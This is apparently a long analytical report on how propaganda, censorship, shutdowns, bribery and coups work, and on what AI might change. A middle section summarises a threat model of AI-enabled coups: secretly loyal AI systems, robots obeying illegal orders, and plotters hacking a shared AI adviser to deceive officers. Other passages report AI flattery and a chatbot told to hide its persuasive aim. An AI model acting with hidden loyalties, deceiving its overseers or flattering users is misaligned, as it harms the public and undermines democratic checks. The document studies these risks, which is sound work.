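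The channel also had less effect in towns with more cable channels. NTV was Russia's only independent national channel, and its effect was more than ten times as large. The two elections differ in many other ways, but both results suggest that an owner gains more from controlling a channel when viewers have few alternatives.

### What the Rwandan evidence can support

The radio station RTLM began broadcasting in Rwanda in July 1993 and soon became the country's most popular station. After extremists seized the government in April 1994, it broadcast on their behalf. Yanagizawa-Drott predicted which villages could receive RTLM from where hills would block its signal, and measured participation in the violence by the number of people local courts later prosecuted in each village. Where coverage was one standard deviation higher, participation was 12% to 13% higher. Another station that did not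 call for genocide had no such effect. He attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 prosecutions nationwide to RTLM.

His finding most relevant to speed is that the broadcasts added about 16,000 organised militia participants in neighbouring villages that could not hear the station, compared with about 6,000 in villages with reception. This fits interviews with perpetrators, which suggest that the radio moved a few local leaders who then recruited others face to face.

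Danning (2018), in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, objects that being able to receive a broadcast doesn't mean people listened to it. The German and Russian studies used radio subscriptions or surveys to confirm that people with a signal tuned in, but no such data exist for Rwanda. Reception was also poor. The signal covered a tenth of the area of the median village, and at least half the area in only 104 of 1,065 villages. Danning also found that adding reception to the model did not help to predict violence in villages he had left out of the calculation.

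That test is demanding, because a factor that caused a tenth of the violence could still add little to predictions dominated by other causes. The missing evidence on listening is the greater weakness, and it makes the figure of 51,000 much less certain than the Russian estimate. But both accounts agree on what the broadcasts contained. Besides spreading hatred, they told Hutus that the authorities would not punish them for killing Tutsis and would let them take the victims' property. A listener could act on that information without changing his opinion of his neighbours.

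### Going along without believing

Most people under an unpopular government do nothing about it. Political scientists have described easier ways to keep people quiet than convincing them with propaganda, so an AI propagandist may not need to persuade millions of people.

Margaret Roberts argues in *Censored* (2018) that Chinese censorship relies more on friction, meaning small demands on people's time and effort, than on fear. A foreign site doesn't load, a search returns nothing, or a post disappears. Determined users can reach blocked sites with a virtual private network (VPN), software that hides which sites they visit. Most people don't bother, and many never learn that there was something to look for. The government also floods the internet with distractions. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2017) estimated that people working for the government post about 448 million comments a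 year, mostly praising the country or changing the subject and seldom arguing with critics.

Censorship that works by making information harder to reach is effective only while people barely notice it. William Hobbs and Roberts (2018) found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, millions of users obtained VPNs to regain access. The VPNs also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and blocked Wikipedia pages, and people who had shown no interest in politics began to read about it.

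Propaganda can help a government even if nobody believes it. Haifeng Huang (2015) surveyed Chinese university students and found that those who knew the state's messages better were no more satisfied with the government, but they rated it as more capable of keeping control and were less willing to join in dissent. He concludes that the propaganda works as a signal, because only a strong state can put the same dull message everywhere and make people sit through it. He surveyed the students only once, so the pattern may instead have arisen because those who already thought the state was strong paid more attention to its messages.

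If Huang is right, AI could weaken propaganda meant to signal a government's strength. Such a signal works only if weak governments would find it hard to send. Once any ministry can generate a million posts in an afternoon, citizens can no longer infer much about a state's strength from how much it posts. Making people attend a lecture or hang a portrait is still hard, so it might keep working as a signal.

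Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real opinion "preference falsification". In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) he uses it to explain how governments that looked secure, such as East Germany's in 1989, fell within weeks. Suppose ten people all dislike the government. The first will protest alone, the second will join if she sees one protester, the third if he sees two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. Once the first goes out, the other nine follow. But if a censor deletes the only video of the first protester, the second sees nobody and stays at home, and so does everyone after her. All ten dislike the government in both cases, but a poll that they answered cautiously would show them content with it.

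If ten people would march only after seeing a video, a censor can stop them by deleting it, without having to persuade anyone. But this control can fail suddenly, because all ten will march if one clip gets through.

Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman's *Spin Dictators* (2022) describes modern autocrats who do depend on belief. They use less open violence than their predecessors and stay in office by convincing the public that they govern well. The educated minority who know better are a danger, so the ruler buys off some of them, much as Peru's intelligence chief bribed broadcasters in the 1990s, and censors others. Such a ruler appears popular, and sometimes is, but he is vulnerable when living standards fall and people can check his claims against what they can buy. In Huang's and Kuran's accounts, a recession need not matter much as long as people still think that the state is strong or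 that others support it.

### The students who did not look

The best experimental evidence on friction comes from Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*. They gave university students in Beijing free tools for getting past the national firewall and followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Free access alone did not lead students to read blocked news. Nearly half of those given the tools never used them, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites.

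For a few months, other students also received encouragement to visit foreign news sites, including small rewards for answering questions about their content. These students started reading the sites and, according to SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*, continued after the rewards stopped. They were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong and 13.7% more likely to know about foreign protests such as the Arab Spring. They also thought worse of the economy and the government, and were 64% more likely to consider studying abroad.

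Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship and so has an interest in the result, reports that the median student moved from the 47th to the 56th percentile across all the outcomes measured. This substantial shift lasted, unlike the effect of a chatbot conversation, probably because the students had formed a habit rather than just heard an argument. However, the outcomes were mostly knowledge, beliefs and plans to leave the country, and emigration removes a government's critics.

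Chen and Yang also found that the students passed information on to others to a measurable but small extent, and they used a simple model to show that censorship could survive even if many citizens gained access to an open internet. In a hypothetical example, if each informed person informs 0.3 others, who each inform 0.3 more, and so on, then every person reached directly leads to about 1.4 informed people in total. Outsiders would have to reach more than a third of the country directly for half of it to learn the news. If each person informed one other, outsiders would need to reach only a handful of people.

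This suggests that a censor doesn't need to block everything, because most people won't make even a small effort to get around the blocks, and hunting down every VPN would take more effort than it was worth. But the censor does need to keep people from being encouraged to seek out foreign news. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang told the American Economic Association. A teacher or an app that repeatedly suggested a foreign article could undermine censorship more than a million unused VPN accounts, and so could a chatbot that mentioned what the domestic press had left out.

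The subjects were university students in Beijing, who are better able than most Chinese people to read foreign news and emigrate. People without a foreign language might respond less, and people with more grievances might respond more.

### What AI changes for a censor

Censorship used to require many readers. Suppose people on a social network write 100 million posts a day. If a person needs ten seconds to read each one, reading them all takes about 278,000 hours, or 35,000 full-time staff. If a small language model processes 100 tokens per post at ten cents per million tokens, it costs about $1,000 a day. Real censors read only some posts, which they chose using lists of forbidden words, and users evaded the lists with puns, pictures and old sayings.

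A language model can recognise wordplay and allusions that people use to evade censorship. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found an unsecured database of 133,000 examples, apparently assembled to train or instruct a model to flag sensitive Chinese content. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from businesses, as well as commentary on Taiwan. One quoted a proverb about monkeys scattering when their tree falls, which a list of banned words would miss. The instructions gave the purpose as "public opinion work", the Chinese authorities' term for managing what people read and say. The newest entries dated from December 2024, and nobody has shown who built the system or whether it was used.

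OpenAI has described attempts of this kind by its own users. In February 2025 it banned accounts whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for collecting posts about Chinese politics and protests from Western platforms. The operators claimed that the tool sent reports to the Chinese authorities. In October OpenAI reported that other users, with apparent links to Chinese government bodies, had asked for a proposal for software that would search foreign social networks for political, ethnic and religious speech. Because these users were asking for help with designs and bugs, the cases are better evidence that officials want such tools than that they already have them.

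In 2023, Russia's communications regulator introduced Oculus, a system that looks for banned material in images and videos. The regulator claimed that Oculus could check more than 200,000 images a day, while an employee averaged about 100 images and 100 videos. It had reason to exaggerate, but even at a tenth of that rate Oculus would do the work of scores of employees.

A model that reads posts cheaply can still misjudge them. If the government really wants to remove 10,000 of the 100 million daily posts, and the model wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about a million harmless posts, or a hundred for every one the censor was after. Deleting them all would annoy many apolitical people and give them the same reason to look for a VPN that Instagram users had in 2014. Even at an error rate of 0.1%, the model would flag about ten harmless posts for each one the censor wanted to remove.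 A sensible censor therefore keeps human reviewers for doubtful cases, or uses quieter measures such as showing a post to fewer people.

Repression also leaves the models meant to recognise dissent with fewer honest examples to learn from, because frightened people write less of what they think. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the digital dictator's dilemma. Speech from freer countries can fill part of the gap, which may be one reason officials are interested in foreign platforms.

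The larger change may come from chatbots that replace search engines. A curious reader can notice how little a filtered search page shows, but omissions are harder to spot in a filtered chatbot's fluent answer. The filtering is still sometimes visible, as in January 2025, when early users of DeepSeek's app watched it write several lines on a forbidden subject, erase them and suggest talking about something else.

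A government can also have chatbot functions switched off on demand. During China's national university entrance exams in June 2025, the chatbots of Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot stopped answering questions about uploaded photographs, to prevent cheating. Few people would object to that, but it showed that competing companies could disable the same feature nationwide for a few days and then restore it. The same arrangement would work for pictures of a demonstration. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked access to some of Grok's posts on X after the chatbot had insulted President Erdoğan. That order applied only to particular answers that people had already read, so it gave the court much less power than control over the model would.

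Citizens can also use AI that a censor cannot reach, because a downloaded model works offline and others can retrain it to remove its refusals, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. They could use it to learn what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, but not to learn of a protest that began this morning, which is the only one Kuran's second person needs to hear about. The behavior of the Beijing students also suggests that few people would take the trouble to install such a model.

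### Nepal's ban

On 4 September 2025 Nepal's government ordered internet providers to block 26 platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, YouTube and X, because the companies had missed a deadline to register with the state. On 8 September thousands of mostly young people marched in Kathmandu and other cities, and police opened fire, killing 19. The government lifted the ban that night. Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned on 9 September, five days after the order, as crowds burned the parliament. More than 70 people died in all, and on 12 September a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, became interim prime minister.

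Corruption and unemployment had caused anger before the ban, and videos about the luxuries of politicians' children had been spreading for weeks. The police shootings may have done more than the ban to bring the government down. But the ban was the opposite of quiet censorship, because on a single day it took away shopping, work and calls to relatives abroad from people who had no interest in politics. Each of them knew that everyone else had lost the same things, so the grievance was close to common knowledge. The videos also kept circulating on TikTok, which stayed open because it had registered.

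If Nepal's government had been able to hide only the videos of politicians' children, far fewer people would have had a reason to march. It could not, because American companies ran most of the platforms and it had no such influence over them, which was partly what the dispute over registration was about. Selective filtering requires either a domestic platform or a foreign one that cooperates. China has spent two decades acquiring domestic platforms, and a poor country of 30 million people cannot do the same in a few months.

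### Turning off the internet

Governments that cannot filter online content can still cut off internet access. The campaign group Access Now counted at least 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, many of them local.

| Country | What the government cut | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, July 2024 | Almost all internet access for about five days, and mobile data for longer | The prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, fled on 5 August |
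| Afghanistan, September 2025 | The whole network for two days | The Taliban faced no challenge and restored it |
| Tanzania, October 2025 | Most access for about five days from election day | The president claimed about 98% of the vote and stayed |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Public access from two days before the election | President Museveni won a seventh term |
| Iran, January 2026 | Nearly all access for weeks, during mass protests | Security forces killed thousands of people and the protests subsided |

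Four of the five governments survived, but the table is weak evidence that the shutdowns helped them. Governments tend to shut down the internet when they are frightened or about to do something they don't want filmed, and all five had other means of control. In Tanzania the authorities had barred or jailed the main opponents before the vote. In Iran the blackout slowed the news of the killing and made it harder to count the dead, but the killing itself is the likelier reason that people went home. In Bangladesh the protests resumed after the connection came back, and the government fell when the army refused to enforce a curfew by shooting.

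Research on older cases is mixed. Navid Hassanpour (2014) found that protests spread to more places in Cairo after Egypt cut off the internet and mobile phones on 28 January 2011, perhaps because people who could no longer follow events on a screen went out to see for themselves. Jan Rydzak (2019) concluded that shutdowns in India pushed protesters from peaceful methods towards violent ones, which need less coordination.

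A shutdown also stops banks, airlines, shops and the state's own propaganda. The Taliban's shutdown was hurting its own ministries within two days. A shutdown can give a government a few days in which to use force, but it cannot keep a population quiet for a year. It also cuts people off from any AI system the government might have used to persuade them.

### Hungary's sixteen years

Hungary's government gradually took control of much of the media without blocking outlets. After Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election, it passed new media laws and put the public broadcasters under central control. The main opposition newspaper closed in 2016. Two years later, owners friendly to the government gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from competition review. Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs (2021) showed that state advertising helped sustain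 this system. It went to outlets whose owners were close to the government, and those outlets covered the government more favorably in return.

Fidesz won again in 2014, 2018 and 2022, each time with a two-thirds majority in parliament. Guriev and Treisman discuss Orbán as one of the rulers who govern through popularity and spin. Electoral rules that favoured the largest party and several years of rising wages also helped him, and nobody has a map of broadcast signal strength that would separate their effects from the media's.

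Viktor Orbán lost the election of 12 April 2026. According to Political Capital's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report* (2026), Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2% of the vote and 141 of the 199 seats, while Fidesz and its ally won 38.6% and 52 seats. Turnout was a record 79.56%. Fidesz's share fell by more than 15 points from the 54.1% it had won four years earlier, while people close to the party still owned most of the news media.

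The media had not become any fairer. ODIHR (2026), the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, found that voters had a genuine choice but that contestants did not compete on equal terms, and that the media it monitored were clearly biased. Observers from the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly described a pro-government media sector much larger and richer than the independent press. They also reported that generative AI had been used to discredit domestic opponents.

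Democracy International's *Beyond Election Day* names corruption, declining public services, inflation and the enrichment of the elite as the decisive issues for voters. The captured media could not talk voters out of these concerns. Annual inflation had passed 25% in early 2023, and people saw the higher prices themselves when they shopped. Guriev and Treisman's theory predicts this weakness for a ruler whose position depends on looking competent.

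Magyar was also hard to dismiss as an outsider because he was a former Orbán loyalist (ETV Bharat, *Hungarian PM Orbán Concedes Defeat In A European Electoral Earthquake*, 2026). He became known in February 2024 through a long interview on Partizán, a political YouTube channel, after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case. Four months later his party won about 30% in the European election. Fidesz owned newspapers and radio stations but had never blocked YouTube or Facebook, so Hungarians could easily see the other side. In Roberts's terms, Fidesz used plenty of flooding but almost no friction.

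Magyar also campaigned in person. D-Hub's *Breaking the Spell* (2026), produced by a network of activists, counts more than 700 towns and villages that he visited and over 2,500 local groups of supporters. The groups also addressed Kuran's problem, because someone in a village where everyone seemed to back Fidesz could meet neighbours who did not. D-Hub judges that Orbán's AI campaign failed to persuade, and describes Magyar turning the AI propaganda into jokes of his own. But campaigners on the winning side are not neutral judges, and, as with the American AI advertisements, an election defeat doesn't show what effect the videos had.

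Still, the result limits how much power anyone can attribute to media capture in a country with open borders and an open internet. Orbán took about eight years to assemble his media, and a new opponent went from his first interview to a constitutional majority in 26 months. D-Hub reports that within a hundred days the new government had itself begun to reshape the media and the courts, sometimes controversially.

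## Winning over officials, officers and other elites

Viktor Orbán lost office because millions of Hungarians voted against him. A government can also fall because a few dozen officers, judges or legislators change sides, and someone who wants power can try to win them over directly.

Winning over elites requires persuading far fewer people than winning an election. In the earlier close-state example, the challenger needed 25,000 voters to switch. A president whose party is ten seats short of a majority needs ten legislators, and his staff can study each of them for months. Elites may be harder to persuade than voters, because they follow politics for a living and people's views seem to move least on subjects they know well. But an official's best choice usually depends on what her colleagues will do. A minister who resigns alone may end her career, but if half the cabinet resigns with her,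 they may bring down the prime minister and she may join the next government. Changing what she expects her colleagues to do may be enough to win her over.

### The point at which an officer joins a coup

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups by officers' expectations of what others will do. He treats a coup as a coordination game. *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, in Good Authority, quotes him defining this as a situation where each person "has an incentive to do what others are doing". Other scholars had described coups as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins. Singh interviewed officers who had taken part in coups in Ghana, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took, according to Orbach's *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients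 of Military Coups* (2017). They joined the side they expected to win, to protect themselves and their soldiers.

A simple rule captures this choice. Let p be the chance that an officer thinks the coup has of succeeding, B what he gains if he joins and it succeeds, and C what he loses if he joins and it fails. If staying out counts as zero, he joins when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, which is the same as

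p > C / (B + C)

Suppose a promotion is worth 2 to a colonel and prison is worth -6. He joins a coup if he thinks its chance of success is above 6/8, or 75%. At first he puts it at 40% and stays in his barracks. Then national radio announces that the whole army has joined. The colonel doubts this, but he knows that competent plotters are more likely to capture the station. If 90% of successful coups and 15% of failed ones capture it, the broadcast multiplies the odds of success by six, from 2:3 to 4:1. He now puts the chance of success at 80%, so he joins.

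An hour later the president appears live on another channel. If that happens in 10% of successful coups and 80% of failed ones, the odds fall to 2 to 1 against, p drops to 33%, and the colonel wants to return to his barracks. His opinion of the president hasn't changed during the evening, and B and C haven't changed either.

The colonel's estimate also affects the outcome. As with Kuran's protesters, the same officers may all join or all stay out without any change in their opinions, depending on what each expects the others to do. A false claim of victory can therefore become true if enough officers believe it.

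Staying out can also be risky, because the winners may purge people who stayed neutral. If the colonel would lose 2 by staying out of a successful coup, his threshold falls from 75% to 6/10, or 60%. In the theoretical working paper *When Coups Win*, Capozza (2026) argues that fear of purges makes undecided people act early. But this fear helps the plotters only up to a point, since officers have little reason to help install a junta that might purge them next.

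### Berlin, Moscow and Ankara

On 20 July 1944 German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. In the first hours, when nobody was sure whether he was alive, the plotters influenced many officers by assuring them that the whole army supported the coup. But the plotters failed to take the radio stations. After the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on the radio that Hitler had survived, even some of their supporters deserted them.

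In Moscow in August 1991, the senior officials who moved against Mikhail Gorbachev had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed them. They also controlled state television, but its evening news showed Yeltsin reading an appeal from the top of a tank. Singh writes that Yeltsin's side spread exaggerated reports that soldiers were abandoning the plotters. The plotters began to doubt that their troops would obey, cancelled an attack on the parliament building and gave up soon afterwards.

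On 15 July 2016, Turkish officers forced a presenter on the state broadcaster, TRT, to read a statement that the military had taken control. They did not control the internet or phone networks, as The Intercept's *Turkey's President Survives Coup Attempt* (2016) describes. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan video-called the private channel CNN Türk and told people to go out into the streets. Soldiers forced CNN Türk off the air only later that night, when the coup was already failing. Crowds surrounded tanks, all the main opposition parties condemned the coup, and the government defeated it within hours.

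Orbach concludes from Turkey that Singh's advice about broadcasting is dated, because plotters in a modern country can hardly silence every channel. In the revised edition of his handbook *Coup d'État*, Edward Luttwak similarly writes that plotters now gain little by seizing "the radio station". Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that the Turkish attempt was a textbook failure, because plotters have to shut down the stations they are not using. These views are compatible, since the Turkish attempt supports the idea that officers and civilians respond to signs of who is winning, while also showing that those signs have become much harder for one side to control.

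This case does not isolate the effect of Erdoğan's video call. The plotters also failed to capture him, and the army commander in Istanbul publicly opposed them. Some writers argue that the government staged the events. A reply in Small Wars Journal (2025) notes that one forecast had ranked Turkey 11th among the countries most likely to have a failed coup in 2016, and adds that a leader may let a real plot go ahead to catch the conspirators. If the government was forewarned, its quick recovery is weaker evidence that the call mattered.

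Germany in 1944 also supports Orbach's objection that Singh gives ideology too little weight. Both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, so after the announcement that he had survived, the plotters could not credibly claim universal support. In Japan in 1936, young officers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them until the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt. The threshold rule can accommodate both cases, because officers' estimates of p include their beliefs about what others hold sacred. But these beliefs limit how far a false message can shift those estimates.

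Singh's statistics cover coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. He found that coups led by senior generals succeed more often. As Australian Outlook explains, he attributes this to their greater ability to persuade other officers that the outcome is settled, which he calls "making a fact". But generals command more troops, so the pattern also fits the battle theory.

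A social media feed is a weaker tool than a broadcast for convincing officers that a coup will succeed. Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019) excerpts an interview in which Singh says that a commander who sees a politician's post cannot know how many other officers have seen it. A broadcast reaches everyone at once, and everyone knows that it does. The owner of a feed could still raise each officer's estimate of the coup's chances separately within hours, by hiding posts from loyal units and promoting videos of surrenders. To imitate a broadcast, the owner would need to show something that all users know everyone is seeing, such as the same banner at the top of every screen.

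### What Montesinos paid

Cash and favours also win over elites, and records from Peru show the prices. Vladimiro Montesinos, President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, ran much of the government in the 1990s. He kept receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed himself handing over the money, partly so that he could threaten anyone who turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare his payments between 1998 and 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

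| Whom he paid | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Judges | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000, from incomplete records |
| Owners of television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the largest channels | Over $3 million |

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and inform on their colleagues. He needed only three of the five judges in a Supreme Court case. Since he could always buy someone else, no single politician or judge had much bargaining power.

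Television was different because one independent channel could expose everything, so Montesinos had to buy every channel with a large audience. The contract with Channel 2 let him review each day's news before it aired. The government had stripped the channel's previous owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his citizenship after he turned against it, and a judge had given control of the channel to minority shareholders. Montesinos did not need to bribe the generals in the same way, because he controlled promotions. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates at the military academy.

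McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because the other checks work mainly through the threat of public exposure. The size of Montesinos's bribes is good evidence of what he feared, but less direct evidence of what constrained him. Channel owners were also richer than judges, so they would have asked for more even if television had been a weaker check.

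He misjudged Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and did not bribe it. On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a video of him paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to switch parties. His own bookkeeper had taken the video from his office. Channel N showed it repeatedly, activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable, and soon the bribed channels showed it too. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax about two months later.

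The video was one of several causes. Economic growth had slowed to 1.2% a year, and the rigged election in May had already brought protesters into the streets. In Ukraine the same year, an opposition politician released secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to manipulate voting and harass opponents. Thousands protested, but the government controlled television and most newspapers, and Kuchma stayed in office.

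AI might help run such a network. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, tapped phones, monitored the news around the clock and met television executives daily to plan the evening bulletins. But making officials easier to approach would not reduce the risk of exposure. If each of 17 targets had an independent 5% chance of going public, the chance that at least one did so would be 58%. With 100 targets it would be over 99%.

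### When a leader no longer needs to win people over

Montesinos depended on a bookkeeper, who was therefore able to betray him. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that these people can refuse, resign or leak. It argues that AI could remove this check. It concerns systems that outperform the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking. Such systems were far beyond any AI that existed when the report appeared.

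One danger is exclusive access to such systems. Davidson and his co-authors expect the number of leading AI projects to shrink as costs rise, as AI speeds up its own development and as governments centralise the work for security reasons. Within a project, restrictions on dangerous capabilities might apply to ordinary employees but not to the chief executive or the head of state. Once AI does the research, human researchers would no longer need access. A handful of people could then have far more capable AI than everyone else, and outsiders might not know, since no law required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

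Those few people could use the systems for political strategy as well as propaganda. An AI workforce could identify which alliances to form, what to offer each potential ally, which legal loopholes to exploit and how to weaken courts and legislatures while keeping each step deniable. In the report's example of an executive coup, a head of state with exclusive access to the systems wins elections by landslides, prosecutes opponents selectively and justifies emergency powers with a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power. He eventually dissolves the legislature without serious opposition.

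The other danger is an AI workforce loyal to one person. A leader could replace officials who might object with systems trained to put his instructions first, including in bodies meant to check him, such as electoral commissions. Developers could also build in a secret loyalty, so that a system appeared to serve the institution while working for someone else. Militaries could deploy robots that obey even illegal orders from the head of state. Under the threshold rule, a colonel joins a coup only if he believes it will probably succeed, but a machine trained to obey would take part whatever the odds. The new ruler could later replace his human allies too, leaving almost nobody able to remove him.

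The report connects to the coordination theory through an imagined military coup. Officers have come to rely on AI for strategic advice, and most use the same system because it is much better than its rivals. The plotters hack it and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and is already a fact. Officers who know that their colleagues use the same adviser can guess that the others have received the same message, which Singh thinks social media cannot make possible.

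### How strong the argument is

Hacking or quietly altering an AI adviser that officials already use would be much faster than replacing an army or a civil service, which would take years. But an officer whose adviser reports a coup can phone another commander, look out of the window or turn on the television. The plotters would have to control those channels too, which the 2016 coup plotters in Turkey failed to do, or the advice would have to stay believable for a few decisive hours.

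Prior expectations also protect stable democracies. The *AI-Enabled Coups* report notes that soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect others to do the same. If the colonel in the earlier example had initially put the chance of success at 1% instead of 40%, the same broadcast would have raised his estimate only to about 6%.

Capozza argues from a model that coup plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of coups, about one half, mainly reflects what plotters stand to win and lose. If he is right, AI that made coups easier would lead to more attempts, but the share that succeeded might hardly change.

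On present evidence, the claim about election landslides is the weakest part of the argument, because the earlier calculations showed that attention limits persuasion more than skill does. Davidson and his co-authors concede that it is unclear how much better than humans AI will become at campaigning, deal-making and strategy. They recommend sharing these capabilities widely, since an adviser that every party can consult gives none of them much advantage. Sharing would not help if one person secretly controlled the system that everyone consulted.

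### Letters, briefings and flattering advice

None of the AI persuasion experiments described earlier recruited serving officials or officers, and nobody has tested the coordination theory by randomly varying what officers hear during a real coup. The existing evidence concerns smaller steps.

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner emailed more than 7,000 American state legislators about six policy issues. Students wrote some of the messages, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote the others. Legislators answered the AI's messages almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. This shows that legislators' offices could not easily tell the two apart, even with a model that is now very old. The replies are not evidence that any legislator changed a vote.

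Letters could still matter by changing what legislators think their voters want. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed voters in New Mexico in 2008 and gave the results to a random half of the state's legislators, who then voted more in line with opinion in their districts. Fake letters would have to have the same effect with false information. Legislators may learn to ignore email, which would hurt real constituents more than lobbyists who can get a meeting. Kalla and Broockman found in a 2016 paper that members of Congress and senior staff were at least three times as likely to meet people when their offices knew those people were donors.

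Accurate information can change what officials do. In Brazil, Jonas Hjort and colleagues invited randomly chosen mayors to a session about research on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. Their towns became about 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters. The policy was cheap and uncontroversial, and the information was true, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether persuasion could get a mayor to help dismantle a court.

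Chatbots can reach officials without a meeting, because some officials already consult them. Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked ChatGPT why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, according to records released in March 2025. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offered Google's Gemini to about three million military staff, civilian employees and contractors. These cases show senior politicians using AI tools that a few companies control, and a military giving its staff access to them, but none shows that AI changed a decision.

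A useful trial would randomly assign legislative offices a neutral or slightly slanted AI assistant, then compare their briefing notes, amendments and votes. No such trial appears to have been published. The nearest evidence is the budget experiment by Fisher and colleagues, in which ordinary people playing a mayor moved money towards a biased chatbot's priorities. Real officials may be harder to sway because they have staff, party lines and opponents who challenge them, but they may be easier to sway on the many minor decisions they make quickly, on subjects they know little about.

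AI flattery could influence leaders even if nobody intends it to. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, a flattering model made people surer that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to make amends, yet they trusted it more than a model that didn't flatter them. The participants were ordinary adults, not politicians. But leaders often have few people around them who will disagree with them, and a president who asks a flattering assistant whether the army would back him could greatly overestimate the chance that it would.

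## How quickly audiences, rivals, courts and companies respond

A slanted chatbot or feed is useful to its owner only until someone notices and responds. Audiences can stop believing it, rivals can answer it, courts can order it to stop, and the company's own staff can undo the slant. The table compares the speed of each kind of response with the time one real response took.

| Channel | Time to deploy | Time to a measured effect | Documented response | Time the response took |
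|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot instructions | Minutes to hours | One conversation | xAI removes the code behind Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | 16 hours |
| Chatbot post-training | Days to weeks | One conversation | OpenAI withdraws the flattering GPT-4o update, April 2025 | About four days |
| Feed ranking | Within a day | Ten days for feelings about the other party, seven weeks for views on issues | European Commission investigates TikTok's feed | Over two years to a preliminary finding |
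| Fake accounts | Hours, if the accounts already exist | No effect on votes measured | X suspends the account behind Russian videos, October 2026 | Until late the next day |
| AI voice calls | Days | No effect on votes measured | US regulator declares AI voices in unsolicited calls illegal, February 2024 | 18 days |
| Blocking social media | Hours | No comparable measurement | Nepal restores 26 platforms after protests, September 2025 | Four days |
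| Control of broadcasting | Years in Hungary | Five weeks for German radio in 1933 | Hungarians vote out Viktor Orbán, April 2026 | 16 years |

The table cannot include a slant that nobody noticed, so responses to a careful operator would probably be slower than these.

### Labels that name the machine and warnings that name the aim

Many lawmakers want AI-made content to carry a label. In July 2024, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes (*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, 2025). They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average. The AI label made no significant difference, although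 almost 95% of the people who saw it believed it. The data don't rule out a reduction of up to about 2 points.

This seems to conflict with older experiments, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), in which people judged arguments less persuasive when a label attributed them to AI. But people's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

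Labels have slightly more effect on pictures, perhaps because people take a picture as evidence that something happened. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading AI images on 7,579 Americans. An "AI-generated" label modestly lowered belief in what the images implied but hardly changed people's stated willingness to share them.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies to ensure people know when they are talking to an AI. In the week before it took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested this kind of disclosure on 1,500 British adults (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Everyone talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy with facts and evidence. It moved opinion by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label throughout.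 At least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to a machine, so the label gave them no new information.

A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. The chatbot's effect fell to 6.3 points. This group also argued back more, thought worse of the campaign and wanted stronger penalties for it.

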